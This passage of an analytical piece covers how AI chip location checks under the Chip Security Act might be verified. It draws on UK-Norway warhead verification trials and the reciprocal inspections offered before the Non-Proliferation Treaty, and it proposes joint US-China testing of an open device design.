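The British and Norwegian trials come closest to what a chip check would need. An inspector can confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but a full measurement would reveal secrets about the warhead's design. The two countries jointly built a detector that hid the measurement and displayed only a yes or no. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the Norwegians played a state with nuclear weapons and the British played the inspectors, using a harmless substitute for a warhead. Because neither side had a reason to cheat, the trials could not establish whether rivals would trust such a device.

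Equal obligations helped address an objection much like Nvidia's. In the 1960s, countries without nuclear weapons feared that international inspections of their nuclear industries would expose commercial secrets and burden them while American competitors were exempt. In December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to the same inspections, except facilities with direct national security significance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The offer can't have been the only reason countries signed, but it addressed their complaint with little risk to American security.

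The Chip Security Act lacks this equality, because it would check American chips abroad but not those at home. That makes sense in a law against smuggling, but the same check would be a poor starting point for an agreement with China, whose officials would be asked to accept a device that the United States had designed and did not accept itself. China has accepted one-sided checks under threat of penalties. After the Commerce Department announced in October 2022 that it would penalise companies whose governments blocked its inspections, Beijing cooperated with some visits, and the department took 25 Chinese entities off a warning list that December. Those inspections covered only individual buyers, and opening a national AI programme would be a much larger concession.

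The main evidence that location checks work at all is the Action Fund's claim about working H100 prototypes, and the Fund campaigns for the bill. A prototype that reports its position to its owner also provides little evidence about whether a smuggler or a state could fake the report. Baker and colleagues want governments and companies to run pilots and pay experts to attack the proposed devices.

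Engineers from rival states, such as the United States and China, could meet in a neutral country, where each team would try to break the same open device design and find out whether it leaked anything beyond the one fact it was supposed to report. Neither government would have to reveal a model or admit an inspector to a data centre. If the device failed, both would learn that before relying on it, and if it survived, each would have evidence from its own engineers instead of the other side's assurance.
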